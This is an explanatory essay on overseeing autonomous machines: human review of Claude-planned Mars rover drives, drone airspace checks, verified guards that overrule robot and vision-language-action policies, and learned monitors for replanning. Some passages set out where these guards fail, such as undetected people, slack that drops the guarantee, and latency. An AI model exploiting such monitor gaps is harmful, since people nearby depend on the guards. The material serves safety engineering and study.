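
### Driving on Mars

Rover operators have approved plans in advance for decades because they have no alternative. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance to Mars as 362 million km, so a signal takes about 20 minutes each way. On one drive in December 2025, the Perseverance rover covered 246 m in two and a half hours, an average of less than 3 cm/s. Even at that speed, it would have travelled about 65 m between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving the reply.

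Human drivers therefore plan a route from waypoint to waypoint, usually no more than 100 m apart, and send it to the rover as a set of commands. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2024) describes two stages of planning. People first draft a long route from orbital images, then plan each local drive using the rover's own pictures and measurements.

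The operators also mark no-go zones and set a time limit for the drive. They limit slip, which is how far the wheels turn without moving the rover forward as expected. They limit the angle of the bogies, the pivoting arms that carry some of the wheels, to guard against ground that is too uneven. They also limit motor current to guard against overload, for instance when a wheel is stuck. Between waypoints, Perseverance can steer around obstacles by itself. If it reaches a limit, it can stop and wait for new instructions, because a stationary rover is normally safe.

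Operators who have time to think can choose better routes. Early in Perseverance's mission, its operators had to choose between crossing a rugged formation called Séítah and taking a detour twice as long. They chose the detour because they expected the rover's automatic navigation to work well there, making it the faster route. According to Lamarre and Kelly, the operators' confidence came mainly from earlier drives on similar ground.

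In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude took over much of the planning for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave it orbital images, slope data and material from years of earlier driving. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

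Before sending the plans, the engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, including its projected positions. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. According to Anthropic, Claude had worked without the ground-level photographs. These showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow passage, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

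The reviewers improved the plan because they had information Claude lacked. If they had looked only at the images Claude used, they might well have missed the same ripples. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. Two successful drives can't show whether reviewers would catch a serious error, particularly once they are used to good plans.

### Reserving airspace for drones

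Software can check plans in advance, so a person doesn't have to approve every one. Under ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548, 2021), software compares planned drone flights before take-off. Each operator's service supplier represents the flight as one or more volumes of airspace, each with horizontal and vertical boundaries, an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. Two flights conflict if a volume from one shares any point in space with a volume from the other and their time ranges overlap.

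The volumes must be large enough to contain the drone's expected errors. For a flight along a set path, these are errors in how the software defines the path, how the drone follows it and how the drone estimates its position. The times need a margin too, since the drone may take off late or meet a headwind. The drone must stay inside the volumes for a specified share of the flight and leave only rarely. Oversized volumes would waste airspace, so operators with more precise drones can reserve less.

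Before accepting a flight, the supplier must check it against the latest information on nearby flights. If the rules forbid conflicts between flights of equal priority, whoever planned first keeps the airspace. Every flight then has one of five states:

| State | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the flight for conflicts | Other suppliers can take its volumes into account |
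| Activated | The operator has begun to use the volumes | The drone must stay inside them |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes or times, or has sent no position for too long | The supplier adds volumes where the drone may go and informs suppliers of nearby flights |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | The supplier replaces the original volumes with ones that cover where the drone may go |
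| Ended | The flight no longer needs the airspace | The supplier deletes the reservation |

Suppose wind pushes a delivery drone out of its volume and towards another drone's reserved path. Its flight becomes nonconforming, and its supplier adds a volume that covers the expected detour, even though this overlaps the other flight. The other flight's supplier receives a warning and can ask for the stray drone's position, if it is available. If the drone returns to its volume and no forbidden conflict remains, its flight becomes activated again. If it stays out longer than a set time, the flight becomes contingent and can't return to the activated state. The operator can also declare a flight contingent immediately, for example after losing control of the drone.

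A drone in the air can't switch off its motors and wait, as STAR and the rovers usually can. Under these rules, leaving the approved volume therefore first triggers a warning and a new reservation instead of an immediate stop. The warning gives others a chance to keep clear, but it doesn't steer any drone. F3548 does not cover last-minute avoidance, and it does not separate drones from aircraft outside the system unless somebody has marked out the airspace for a crewed flight.

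According to ASTM's safety analysis, checking flight plans in this way makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends heavily on how many drones take part and how often they leave their volumes. ASTM therefore requires suppliers to track how well each operator's flights keep to their volumes over time, since frequent departures may mean the operator made the volumes too small. The *UFT Final Report*, on a field test by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found that the shared information helped operators plan better, but that this long-term tracking still needed work.

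### What the reviewer did not foresee

Critics object that an approval covers only the conditions that the reviewer could imagine. Early in the mission of Curiosity, an older Mars rover, sharp rocks wore down the wheels faster than expected. The rocks were too small to appear on orbital maps, so the operators worked out which types of ground contained them and generally preferred softer terrain. But the softer terrain included Hidden Valley, a field of large sand ripples where the rover slipped more than it had on earlier ripples and needed several Martian days to return to the entrance. Another rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. If experienced drivers with plenty of time can miss such hazards, a factory technician who approves a robot's path will miss some too.

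Supporters reply that a reviewer does not need to foresee the cause of a problem if the approval limits its effects. Nobody has to predict which ripple will be soft if the rover measures its slip and stops at the limit. STAR's markers work similarly, since a shift of more than 3 mm calls for a new plan whether a stitch, a breath or an assistant moved the tissue. Writing the assumptions down makes this possible, because assumptions that stay in the reviewer's head can turn out to be wrong without anybody noticing.

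I find no way around one limit of this reply, which is that a machine can monitor only what somebody decided to measure.

STAR's check covered the tissue's position but not whether both layers were in the jaw. A limit for a single drive may also miss damage that builds up over many drives, such as wheel wear.

Monitoring also takes time, because the plan goes back to a person whenever an assumption fails. In the live pigs, planning took STAR's operator 8.5 minutes on average and supervision another 10.2, while the surgeon finished the whole join in under 26 minutes. Lamarre and Kelly cite a study of three of Curiosity's science campaigns in which 48% of Martian days contributed little to the mission's goals, and they list lost productivity as a drawback of relying on people on Earth. Looser limits would save time but would also let the machine continue under conditions the reviewer never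 considered.

For the example arm, how often the checks run matters as much as what they check. STAR can wait between stitches and a rover can wait overnight, but the arm can't wait when a hand enters its path. Checking that the bench is clear protects the hand only if a sensor detects it and braking starts within the 0.2 s available. If a camera checked the bench once a second, the arm could travel a metre between checks.

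## The case for a verified guard that can overrule the AI

A program can check whether the bench is clear many times within the 0.2 s that the example arm has before it must brake, with no lapses in attention. Supporters of a verified guard want to let such a program overrule the AI's commands. Engineers can prove properties of a small program whose only job is to stop the arm in time, whereas nobody can prove what a large learned policy will do in every situation. If the proof holds whatever the policy commands, engineers don't have to verify the policy.

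### A simple controller behind a complex one

The idea predates today's learned policies. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers try new control software on a running machine without endangering it. A sophisticated but not fully verified controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified one stands by. Switching logic monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller when necessary. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller was new, while its secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

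The switching logic has to act while the simple controller can still recover, since even perfect braking is useless if it starts too late. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, give a formal version of the rule. They start with a safe set Ω, which contains states from which the backup controller can avoid a collision indefinitely, whatever the people nearby do. In state x, the guard accepts a command u only if

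f(x, u, w) ∈ Ω for every action w the person could take

Here, f gives the next state of the machine and the person. If any possible next state lies outside Ω, the backup controller takes over for that step. The rule does not depend on where u came from, so the guarantee holds for any controller, including a badly trained one.

In the running example, the backup controller only brakes. The tip needs 0.1 m to stop from 1 m/s, so the safe set at that speed contains every position at least 0.1 m from the technician's resting hand. Because the guard takes time to act, it must overrule any command to continue at full speed once the tip is 0.15 m from the hand, since waiting until 0.14 m would leave too little distance to stop.

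Aviation engineers call this kind of design run-time assurance, and ASTM has had a standard practice for it, F3269, since 2017. F-16 fighters carry a guard that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The guard overrules a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness, but waits until almost the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying.

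### Checking a way to stop before every step

A technician's hand is usually moving, so the guard also needs to know where it could go. A reachable set contains every state a system could be in at a given time, for all its possible starting states, actions and disturbances. For a hand that moves at no more than 2 m/s, the set of positions it could reach after t seconds lies within a ball around its measured position, with a radius of 2t metres plus the measurement error. The example arm needs 0.25 s to stop (0.05 s for the guard and 0.2 s for braking), and in that time the hand could move half a metre in any direction.

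Computers generally can't calculate reachable sets exactly, so engineers calculate a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. This approximation can cause an unnecessary stop but not a missed collision.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used reachable sets to build a guard for a simulated arm with six joints. A policy trained by trial and error chose new target positions for the joints five times a second. The guard, which they call a shield, ran 250 times a second, and each check took 0.5 ms on average on a laptop. In every 4 ms cycle, the guard works as follows:

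1. It takes the next 4 ms of the intended motion towards the policy's target.
2. It adds a complete braking motion that continues along the same path until the arm stands still. This is the failsafe trajectory.
3. It calculates the space that each part of the arm could occupy during the step and the braking, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time. To keep this fast, it encloses both in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
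4. If no arm capsule touches a body capsule, the arm carries out the step and the guard keeps the new braking motion in reserve. If any of them touch, the arm follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

Thumm and Althoff limited the arm's joints to an acceleration of 2 rad/s² in ordinary motion but allowed 10 rad/s² for braking. The lower limit keeps the policy's movements smooth, and the higher one lets the guard intervene later because the arm can stop faster.

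The proof that this works is by induction. The arm begins at rest, which is a safe state. Suppose it enters some cycle with a verified braking motion in reserve. If the new check succeeds, the arm takes one safe step and has a new verified braking motion to follow it. If the check fails, the arm starts the old braking motion, which is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the arm stopped. Either way, the arm enters the next cycle with a verified way to stop, so the same argument applies to every later cycle.

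The conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that no part of a person's body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure that Thumm and Althoff take from the safety standard ISO 13855. A person throwing a ball would violate this assumption, since a throwing hand moves much faster. The second is that the sensors measure the positions of the person's joints to within a known error. The third is that the arm follows its planned motion exactly, although an earlier method by Althoff's group can allow for deviations.

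The guarantee is only that the arm will be stationary before a person can touch it, so a person can still walk into it.

Thumm and Althoff tested the guard with recorded movements of a person who walks up to a table and works there with a wrench. In one experiment, the robot arm had to reach random positions. It hit the person while moving in about 20% of training episodes without the guard and in none with it. By the end of training, both versions reached their target about 65% of the time. About 10% of the guarded episodes ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, and the other 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

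In another experiment, the person always stood on the shortest path. The unguarded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the target. The guarded policy learned to go around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the guard gave the policy more time to find out what worked. All of these experiments were run in simulation, where the experimenters choose how accurate the measurements are.

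### Changing a command as little as possible

A guard doesn't have to choose between accepting a command and braking. With a control barrier function, it can change the command just enough to keep it safe. The function, h, measures how much safety margin remains. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The guard requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A machine that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition therefore never crosses the boundary.

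Suppose the example arm must keep its tip at least 10 cm from the technician's hand. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.1. While the hand is still, h falls at the speed v with which the tip approaches, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.1). With α set to 4 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s from 35 cm away, 0.8 m/s from 30 cm, 0.4 m/s from 20 cm, and not at all from 10 cm. An arm following this curve decelerates at no more than 4 m/s², which its brakes can deliver. If α were above 5, the arm would have to brake harder at full speed than it can.

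The guard then looks for the allowed command that is closest to what the policy wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose the tip is 20 cm from the hand, and the policy commands it to move at 0.8 m/s towards the hand and 0.6 m/s sideways. The guard cuts the speed towards the hand to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm veers past the hand instead of stopping, and the policy may still complete its task.

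The guard's conditions are harder to satisfy when the hand is moving. With the hand 20 cm away, the margin can shrink at no more than 0.4 m/s under those conditions, so if the hand approaches at 0.5 m/s, the arm must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. If a wall or a second person behind the arm prevents this, no command satisfies every condition, and the guard needs a fallback such as an emergency stop.

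### Guards for vision-language-action models

Training alone doesn't seem to make VLAs avoid collisions reliably. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in simulation on tasks such as reaching around clutter or a person's hand holding an object. The best overall was π0.5, from Physical Intelligence. It collided in 75.7% of trials without training for these tasks, and in 60.3% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. Demonstrations of obstacle avoidance helped much more. In a test with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar hand positions, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of trials after 50 such demonstrations per task, and still in 10.0% after 500.

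Cui and colleagues therefore also tried a guard. A barrier function can correct each action separately, but they warn that this can make the arm jitter, since a VLA plans its actions as a connected chunk. Their guard corrects the whole chunk at once. It looks for a new sequence of actions that stays close to the VLA's sequence, changes smoothly from one action to the next, and satisfies a step-by-step version of the barrier condition:

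h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) − ξ

Here, γ is the share of the margin that the arm may use up in one step. At 20 Hz, a γ of 0.2 corresponds to the α of 4 in the example above. The last term, ξ, is a slack variable. It lets the guard violate the condition, but adds a penalty to the total that the optimisation minimises. With slack, the guard still has an answer when the condition is impossible to meet, but the guarantee is lost, because the answer with the lowest total may violate the limit.

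Cui and colleagues told a VLA controlling a real robot arm to put a blue bowl on a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the guard, but went around it and finished the task when the guard was on. The demonstration used a stationary bottle and didn't measure how often the guard works. The guard also corrects a chunk of actions only before the robot starts it, so with ten actions per chunk, the example arm could travel half a metre based on a prediction of where everything would be.

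In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that updates at every step. A robot's guard can't keep the gripper away from all objects, because the robot has to touch the one it is picking up. Earlier guards used a vision-language model to identify which objects were obstacles. This was so slow that they did it only once, at the start, and the result went out of date as soon as something moved.

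Attention heads are small components that weigh how much each patch of the image matters. Park and colleagues found that one of the heads in π0.5 reliably focuses on the object that the policy is about to approach. Their guard reads this head at every step and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If the head doesn't clearly favour one object, the guard treats them all as obstacles. It then encloses the gripper and each obstacle in ellipsoids and uses a barrier function to find the permitted command closest to the policy's. If no command is permitted, it stops the robot.

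They compared this guard with one that received the exact position of a single obstacle at the start and never updated it. The table averages their results over four groups of simulated tasks. A safe success is an episode in which the robot completed the task without touching an obstacle.

| | No guard | Guard fixed at the start | Guard updated every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, stationary obstacles | 82% | 21% | 27% |
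| Collisions, moving obstacles | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Safe successes, stationary obstacles | 16% | 59% | 57% |
| Safe successes, moving obstacles | 21% | 26% | 56% |

When obstacles moved, the fixed guard was hardly better than none. With the updated guard, the robot still hit something in more than a quarter of episodes, so it is hard to call that guard verified. Park and colleagues describe their barrier function as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate against collisions. The function protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things. The ellipsoids can also be too small or in the wrong place when the camera data are noisy.

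### What the guard leaves to the motor loop

The updated guard takes 49.3 ms per step, within the 50 ms budget at 20 Hz. Detecting the objects takes 19.3 ms, locating them in space 9.1 ms, working out the target 9.4 ms and solving the optimisation 11.4 ms, while reading the attention head takes less than 1 ms. The policy takes 243 ms for each chunk of eight actions. It can keep up because a chunk lasts 400 ms and the policy ran on a separate graphics card in the test.

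The 49.3 ms is an average over 200 steps, and a margin of 0.7 ms leaves almost no room for a slow step. Park and colleagues also ran their test on powerful workstation graphics cards, which few robots carry. They suggest a lighter object detector or smaller images to save time.

Even with a guard that fits the 50 ms budget, the robot can take almost 100 ms to respond. If an obstacle appears just after the camera takes a picture, almost 50 ms may pass before the next one, and the guard then needs another 49.3 ms to process it. At 1 m/s, the example arm would travel 10 cm before it began to brake and 20 cm before it stopped, instead of the 15 cm calculated for a guard with a total latency of 50 ms. A hand 30 cm away would still be safe, but only if it stayed still.

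A 1 kHz motor loop runs 50 cycles between two commands from the guard. It converts the desired gripper motion into joint motion, which also determines where the elbow goes, and corrects small errors. The guard doesn't observe any of this. Park and colleagues treat the motor controller as a black box, so their safety margin holds on the real arm only to the extent that the controller follows the guard's commands. If the gripper hits a shelf, the contact force can rise and do damage well before the next command arrives. Limits on force and torque must therefore be built into the motor loop or the hardware.

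The robot moves less between checks when the guard is faster. With Thumm and Althoff's 4 ms cycle, the motor loop runs only four times between checks, and a tip moving at 1 m/s advances 4 mm. Their guard is fast partly because a motion-capture system gives it the person's position, so it doesn't have to find the person in a camera image.

### Rules for whole tasks

Some dangers have little to do with distance. A robot may move smoothly while carrying a knife into a room it isn't allowed to enter. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a guard for such cases in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Their "runtime governance layer" sits between an AI agent that plans tasks and the software that carries them out.

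In this design, the agent must request a capability, such as "grasp object", rather than command the robot directly. Each capability comes with a description of its risks, the permissions it needs and how to undo it. The layer first checks whether the robot may use the capability in its present surroundings. It then applies rules on matters such as force, speed and forbidden zones, and can allow, change or refuse the request, or refer it to a person. Near people, for instance, it might allow a grasp only at reduced speed and force. While the robot works, a monitor compares its behaviour with the rules, and a recovery component can pause the task, retry it or return the robot to an earlier safe state. The layer also logs every decision.

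Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both checks, because the design provides no other route. The proof does not show that the rules are right or that the checks catch every violation. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and the rest passed both checks.

The layer did less well once the robot was moving. It detected 61.3% of violations that began during a task, and the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases. This was still a clear improvement on filters that only check requests in advance, which stopped just as many unauthorised actions but detected none of the later violations. The layer detected people who came too close only 24.8% of the time, mainly because it checked for them in only one of the four test environments.

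These detection rates are weak evidence about real robots. The experimenters gave the simulated monitor a fixed probability of noticing each violation instead of modelling a sensor that might miss a person. That probability averaged 60% across the four environments, so the measured 61.3% largely reproduces the setting. When they varied the probability from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0 to 96.4%. Qin and colleagues argue that a lower setting avoids false alarms where nobody is at risk, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for that sweep, so the results can't show how many false alarms would come with the extra detection.

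In simulation, the layer checks a request in less than a microsecond, though communication between programs on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. Qin and colleagues nevertheless advise against using it in control loops that must respond within a millisecond, and recommend barrier functions or hardware interlocks instead. The layer also has trouble checking policies that turn images directly into motion, as many VLAs do, because they never request a named capability. A developer could place the layer above the VLA and a barrier function below it. The layer would then allow or block a request to fetch the knife, and the barrier function would keep the arm away from people as it moved.

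### Does the guard stop the robot too often?

A guard that allows for everything a person could do will often slow or stop the arm for movements the person never makes. In the running example, a hand resting 30 cm away requires no braking until the arm's tip is within 15 cm of it. If the guard assumes that the hand might come towards the arm at 2 m/s, the arm can move at 1 m/s only when the hand is at least 65 cm away, because the hand could cover 50 cm while the arm travels 15 cm. With the hand at 30 cm, the top speed falls to about 0.4 m/s. Where people and robots share a bench, the arm might spend much of the day moving slowly or standing still. Besides losing time, frequent stops tempt people to switch the guard off.

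*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) answers this objection with a less demanding definition of safety. Its guard, SARA shield, keeps the failsafe trajectories but lets the arm touch a person if it is moving too slowly to injure them. The guard also checks whether the arm could trap a body part against the table or only bump the person, since someone who can move away tolerates a harder knock.

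To compare guards, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks or driving screws, and simulated a robot arm working in the same space. They measured how much of its planned motion the arm completed under each guard, compared with an arm that had no guard.

| Guard | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stops when anyone comes within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
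| Stops before any possible contact, using reachable sets | 59.2% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Much of the caution in older systems came from crude rules rather than from the demand for proof. Replacing a fixed zone with reachable sets made the arm almost nine times as productive, even though it still had to stop before anyone could touch it. The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary robot and had no reason to react to it, but a test with a real moving arm gave similar figures of 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the guard that stops the arm before contact.

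SARA shield gains its speed by making additional assumptions. It needs a map of every surface the arm could trap somebody against. It also assumes that people don't move into the arm in a way that makes the impact harder, whereas the older guard only had to stop the arm in time. A technician who turns round quickly without seeing the arm might break that assumption.

Hu and colleagues change the planner rather than the guard. A planner that doesn't account for the guard will keep proposing efficient motions that the guard then interrupts. For example, if a self-driving car is trying to overtake a distracted driver, such a planner may trigger one emergency manoeuvre after another. Their planner estimates how likely the other driver is to do something that would trigger the guard, and counts the emergency manoeuvre as a penalty when it chooses a path. In simulated driving with recorded human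 trajectories, it performed at least 16% better on average than a comparable planner without this foresight. The guard can still overrule the planner, so a wrong prediction about the driver makes the trip slower or less comfortable but not less safe.

For robot arms, these replies together largely answer the objection that the guard is too cautious. They are less convincing for a walking humanoid, because its guard needs a verified way to regain balance and a safe set that is much harder to calculate.

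### What if the guard doesn't see the person?

Every guard described here relies on sensors to locate people and objects. A proof that assumes the sensors measure a hand's position to within 2 cm does not apply when the sensors miss the hand.

Thumm and colleagues reply that a guard can allow for imperfect sensors as long as the size of their imperfections is known. SARA shield enlarges the person's reachable set to cover the measurement error and the delay. In the running example, an error of 2 cm would add 2 cm to the set, and a delay of 50 ms would add another 10 cm for a hand that can move at 2 m/s. The arm would slow down earlier, but the proof would still hold.

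This works for errors with a known limit, such as a position that is wrong by up to 2 cm. But a camera that mistakes a sleeve for part of the bench doesn't report the arm inside it at all. The guard of Park and colleagues has this weakness too, because its list of obstacles leaves out any object that its detector doesn't recognise. Treating everything as an obstacle when in doubt helps only with things that the detector has found.

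A guard can avoid some of these failures by using simpler sensors. Thumm and Althoff note that their method also works with light curtains, which are rows of light beams that detect anything crossing them. A light curtain can't confuse a sleeve with a bench, because it doesn't classify what it detects. But it can't track a hand after it crosses the beam, so the guard has to assume the worst case and the arm moves more cautiously. Researchers have also trained guards on data to recognise dangers that are hard to express as a distance, but the proofs for these guards are much weaker.

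The choice of sensor matters most when the guard and the policy share it. If both rely on the same camera, glare can blind both at once, and the guard will approve a command it should stop. In the Tempe crash, a guard that relied on path predictions from Uber's software would have repeated their errors. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was separate from that software.

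## The case for learned monitors

Even with perfect sensors, a guard can check only what its engineers have defined. Suppose the example arm stays on its planned line, keeps to its speed limit and never comes near the technician's hand, but sets its part down on a box of glass slides and breaks them. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) list other failures of this kind in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*: a robot may topple an object indirectly, spill a liquid, destabilise a stack or grasp something from an unsafe side. A programmer can't easily express these failures as a distance for a barrier function to maintain.

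A technician would recognise most of these failures at a glance. Supporters of learned monitors want software to learn the same skill from examples and apply it several times a second for a whole shift, even though this means giving up the guard's proof. With a learned monitor, "the task is going wrong" means that the scene or the robot's commands resemble failures in the training data.

Trouble doesn't always start in the scene. The policy's own output may be out of date, and much recent work tries to detect that.

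### How an action chunk goes stale

A policy computes each action chunk from a camera image. The world keeps moving during the computation, and the image may be a second old by the time the robot reaches the last action. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between two intervals. Suppose the policy starts computing at time step t and takes Δ steps to finish, and the robot then carries out K actions from the chunk. The policy planned those actions for the steps from t to t + K, but the robot carries them out from t + Δ to t + Δ + K.

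VLAs usually run synchronously, which means that the robot waits for a chunk, carries it out and then waits for the next. If something changes just after the camera takes its picture, the robot must finish the current computation, the whole chunk and another computation before it can respond. With L for the time per computation and D for the duration of the chunk, the worst-case delay is

D + 2L

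In asynchronous inference, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, and the robot switches as soon as the new chunk is ready. The worst case falls to 2L. Tang and colleagues measured L at 23.2 ms for π0.5 on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. With half-second chunks, the worst case is therefore 546.4 ms for synchronous inference and 46.4 ms for asynchronous inference. The laptop in their robot demonstrations ran only 15 computations a second, which makes 2L roughly 0.13 s.

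If the example arm takes 50 ms per computation and uses half-second chunks, it could travel 60 cm before responding to a hand in its path under synchronous inference, but only 10 cm under asynchronous inference. The shorter distance leaves enough room to stop before reaching a hand 30 cm away. This assumes that the policy brakes when the hand appears in the image, which nobody has proved.

When a robot switches chunks in mid-motion, the new chunk is planned from where the robot was when the computation began, though it may have moved since. VLASH corrects this by adding the actions the robot will carry out during the computation to its measured position. If the robot is at s₁ and will carry out actions a₁ and a₂ in that time, the policy receives s₁ + a₁ + a₂ as its starting position. Tang and colleagues had to fine-tune the policies for this, since VLAs tend to rely on the image and neglect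 the position data. With VLASH, π0.5 returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, but it returned none with synchronous inference or either of two other asynchronous methods.

VLASH can predict the robot's position from the robot's commands. It has no such information about people, so the policy still works from an image that shows the technician's hand where it used to be.

### What replanning more often gains and costs

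Carrying out fewer actions from each chunk is an obvious remedy for stale chunks, but it can make a policy perform worse. Li, Han and colleagues tested this with π0.5 in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (November 2026). In one task, a robot arm had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt and put it in a bowl. After 1,000 steps of training for the task, the policy did best with an execution horizon of 5 actions, but after 5,000 steps it did best with 15. The policy trained for 5,000 steps barely moved during the first actions of each chunk, so when it had to replan after five, it computed another slow start from almost the same image and made little progress.

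The cost of short horizons shows in that version's successful attempts:

| Execution horizon | Policy computations per attempt | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actions | 61 | 15.1 s |
| 10 actions | 22.5 | 11.0 s |
| 15 actions | 12.1 | 8.6 s |

Short horizons helped more when the policy ran asynchronously. At a horizon of 10, synchronous versions succeeded in 20% of attempts and asynchronous versions in 60 to 75%, because a synchronous robot stands still during every computation while the belt carries the cube away. The best method fitted each new chunk of actions to the motion just completed, so the arm never had to jump. A method that only delivered the first new action sooner did no better than a slower one with smoother transitions between chunks.

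Playing the actions faster also made a large difference. On the fast belt, the best method succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts at 20 actions a second and 14 of 15 at 30. With so few attempts, smaller differences in the study could easily be due to chance. The fast belt also moved at only 5 cm/s, whereas Thumm and Althoff's guard allows for a hand moving at 2 m/s, forty times as fast. Quicker replanning helps a robot catch up with a cube, but these experiments don't show that it would keep the robot from hitting somebody.

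The best horizon varies, so it seems sensible to let software choose it for each chunk. Li and colleagues tried a method that samples 20 chunks and replans early if they differ widely, but it never beat the best fixed horizon. Chunks can differ because several actions are equally good, in which case a new image changes nothing, and they can agree even when the object is about to move. Sampling them also increased the wait for the first new action from 0.14 to 0.29 s.

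### Three ways to choose the horizon

Newer methods look for a better signal than disagreement among actions. CA³C, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, compares predicted outcomes instead. The policy proposes three chunks, and a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change, predicts the result of each. For every future step k, the software calculates

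U(k) = D(k) / M(k)

where D is how far the three predicted scenes spread around their average and M is how far they have moved from the present scene. If all three chunks bring a cup to the same place by different routes, U stays low. If one of them knocks the cup over, U rises. The software fits a straight line to U over the coming steps, and then a line with an upward bend. If the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity, the robot replans at the bend. Otherwise, it carries out as much of the chunk as it can.

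Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Replan?*, train a small network, BCP, to decide whether the robot should continue its current plan or replan. They had noticed that timing alone affects success. They kept the horizon fixed at 50 actions and shifted when the robot replanned. Average success was 82.5% with the worst timing for each task and 93.7% with the best, though some of this gap is probably chance, because they picked the best and worst of 50 timings per task.

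BCP considers stopping after 15 actions, then after 20, and so on up to 50. At each point i it outputs a probability pᵢ of continuing, so the probability of stopping at the k-th point (before the last) is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ)

For example, if the probability of continuing is 0.9 at 15 actions and 0.5 at 20, the robot stops after 20 actions with a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. Nobody can label the right stopping point for a chunk, because the effect of stopping there depends on every later decision. Xu and colleagues therefore train the network by trial and error. A failed attempt gets no reward, and a successful one gets a larger reward if it needed fewer policy computations. If the reward didn't depend on the number of computations, the network would tend to replan too often.

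*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from inside the action model. Policies such as π0.5 start with random noise and refine it into a chunk of actions over several steps. ChunkTrust measures how much of the motion consists of rapid variation, and whether that share keeps changing during refinement. It also measures whether the robot's speed would stay even where the new motion joins the old. The basic version needs no training. In 1,600 simulated attempts with a fixed horizon, the policy failed 50.2% of the time when both signals looked good and 97.4% when both looked bad.

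The main tests of all three methods were in simulation. LIBERO-Plus varies the starting positions and layouts of tabletop tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 contains tasks for robots with two arms.

| Method | Basis for the decision | Benchmark and policy | Success with a fixed horizon | Success with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA³C | Agreement among predicted outcomes | LIBERO-Plus (24 tasks), π0.5 | 88.1% | 93.5% |
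| BCP | Trained continue-or-replan decision | RoboTwin 2.0 (50 tasks), LingBot-VLA | 89.9% | 93.9% |
| ChunkTrust | Evidence from inside the action model | RoboTwin 2.0 (50 tasks), π0.5 | 56.7% | 63.5% |

The methods can't be ranked from the table because their policies and benchmarks differ. CA³C's baseline always carried out 5 actions, but a fixed horizon of 8 or 10 actions reached 92.9% in a smaller test. Most of CA³C's improvement may therefore come from longer horizons rather than from choosing them case by case. CA³C also has to run a world model three times whenever it replans, and an inaccurate world model can predict agreement where there is none.

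The evidence for BCP is stronger. It beat fixed horizons of 20, 30 and 40 actions as well as its baseline of 50, and it added 2 ms to a computation that took 938 ms. On a real robot, it raised the success rate for grasping a slippery bottle from 74% to 92%, and for hanging a mug on a rack from 44% to 84%. ChunkTrust also adds little computing time, under 4 ms per decision in one test. On four household tasks with a real robot, it raised a score for partial progress from 50.4% to 57.5%.

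None of these methods would protect a hand that suddenly enters the arm's path. Each chooses the horizon before the robot starts to move, and the robot then carries out that many actions without using new images. BCP's shortest option in simulation, 15 actions at 50 Hz, takes 0.3 s, but the example arm has only 0.2 s before it must brake. The policy would then need almost another second to compute a new chunk.

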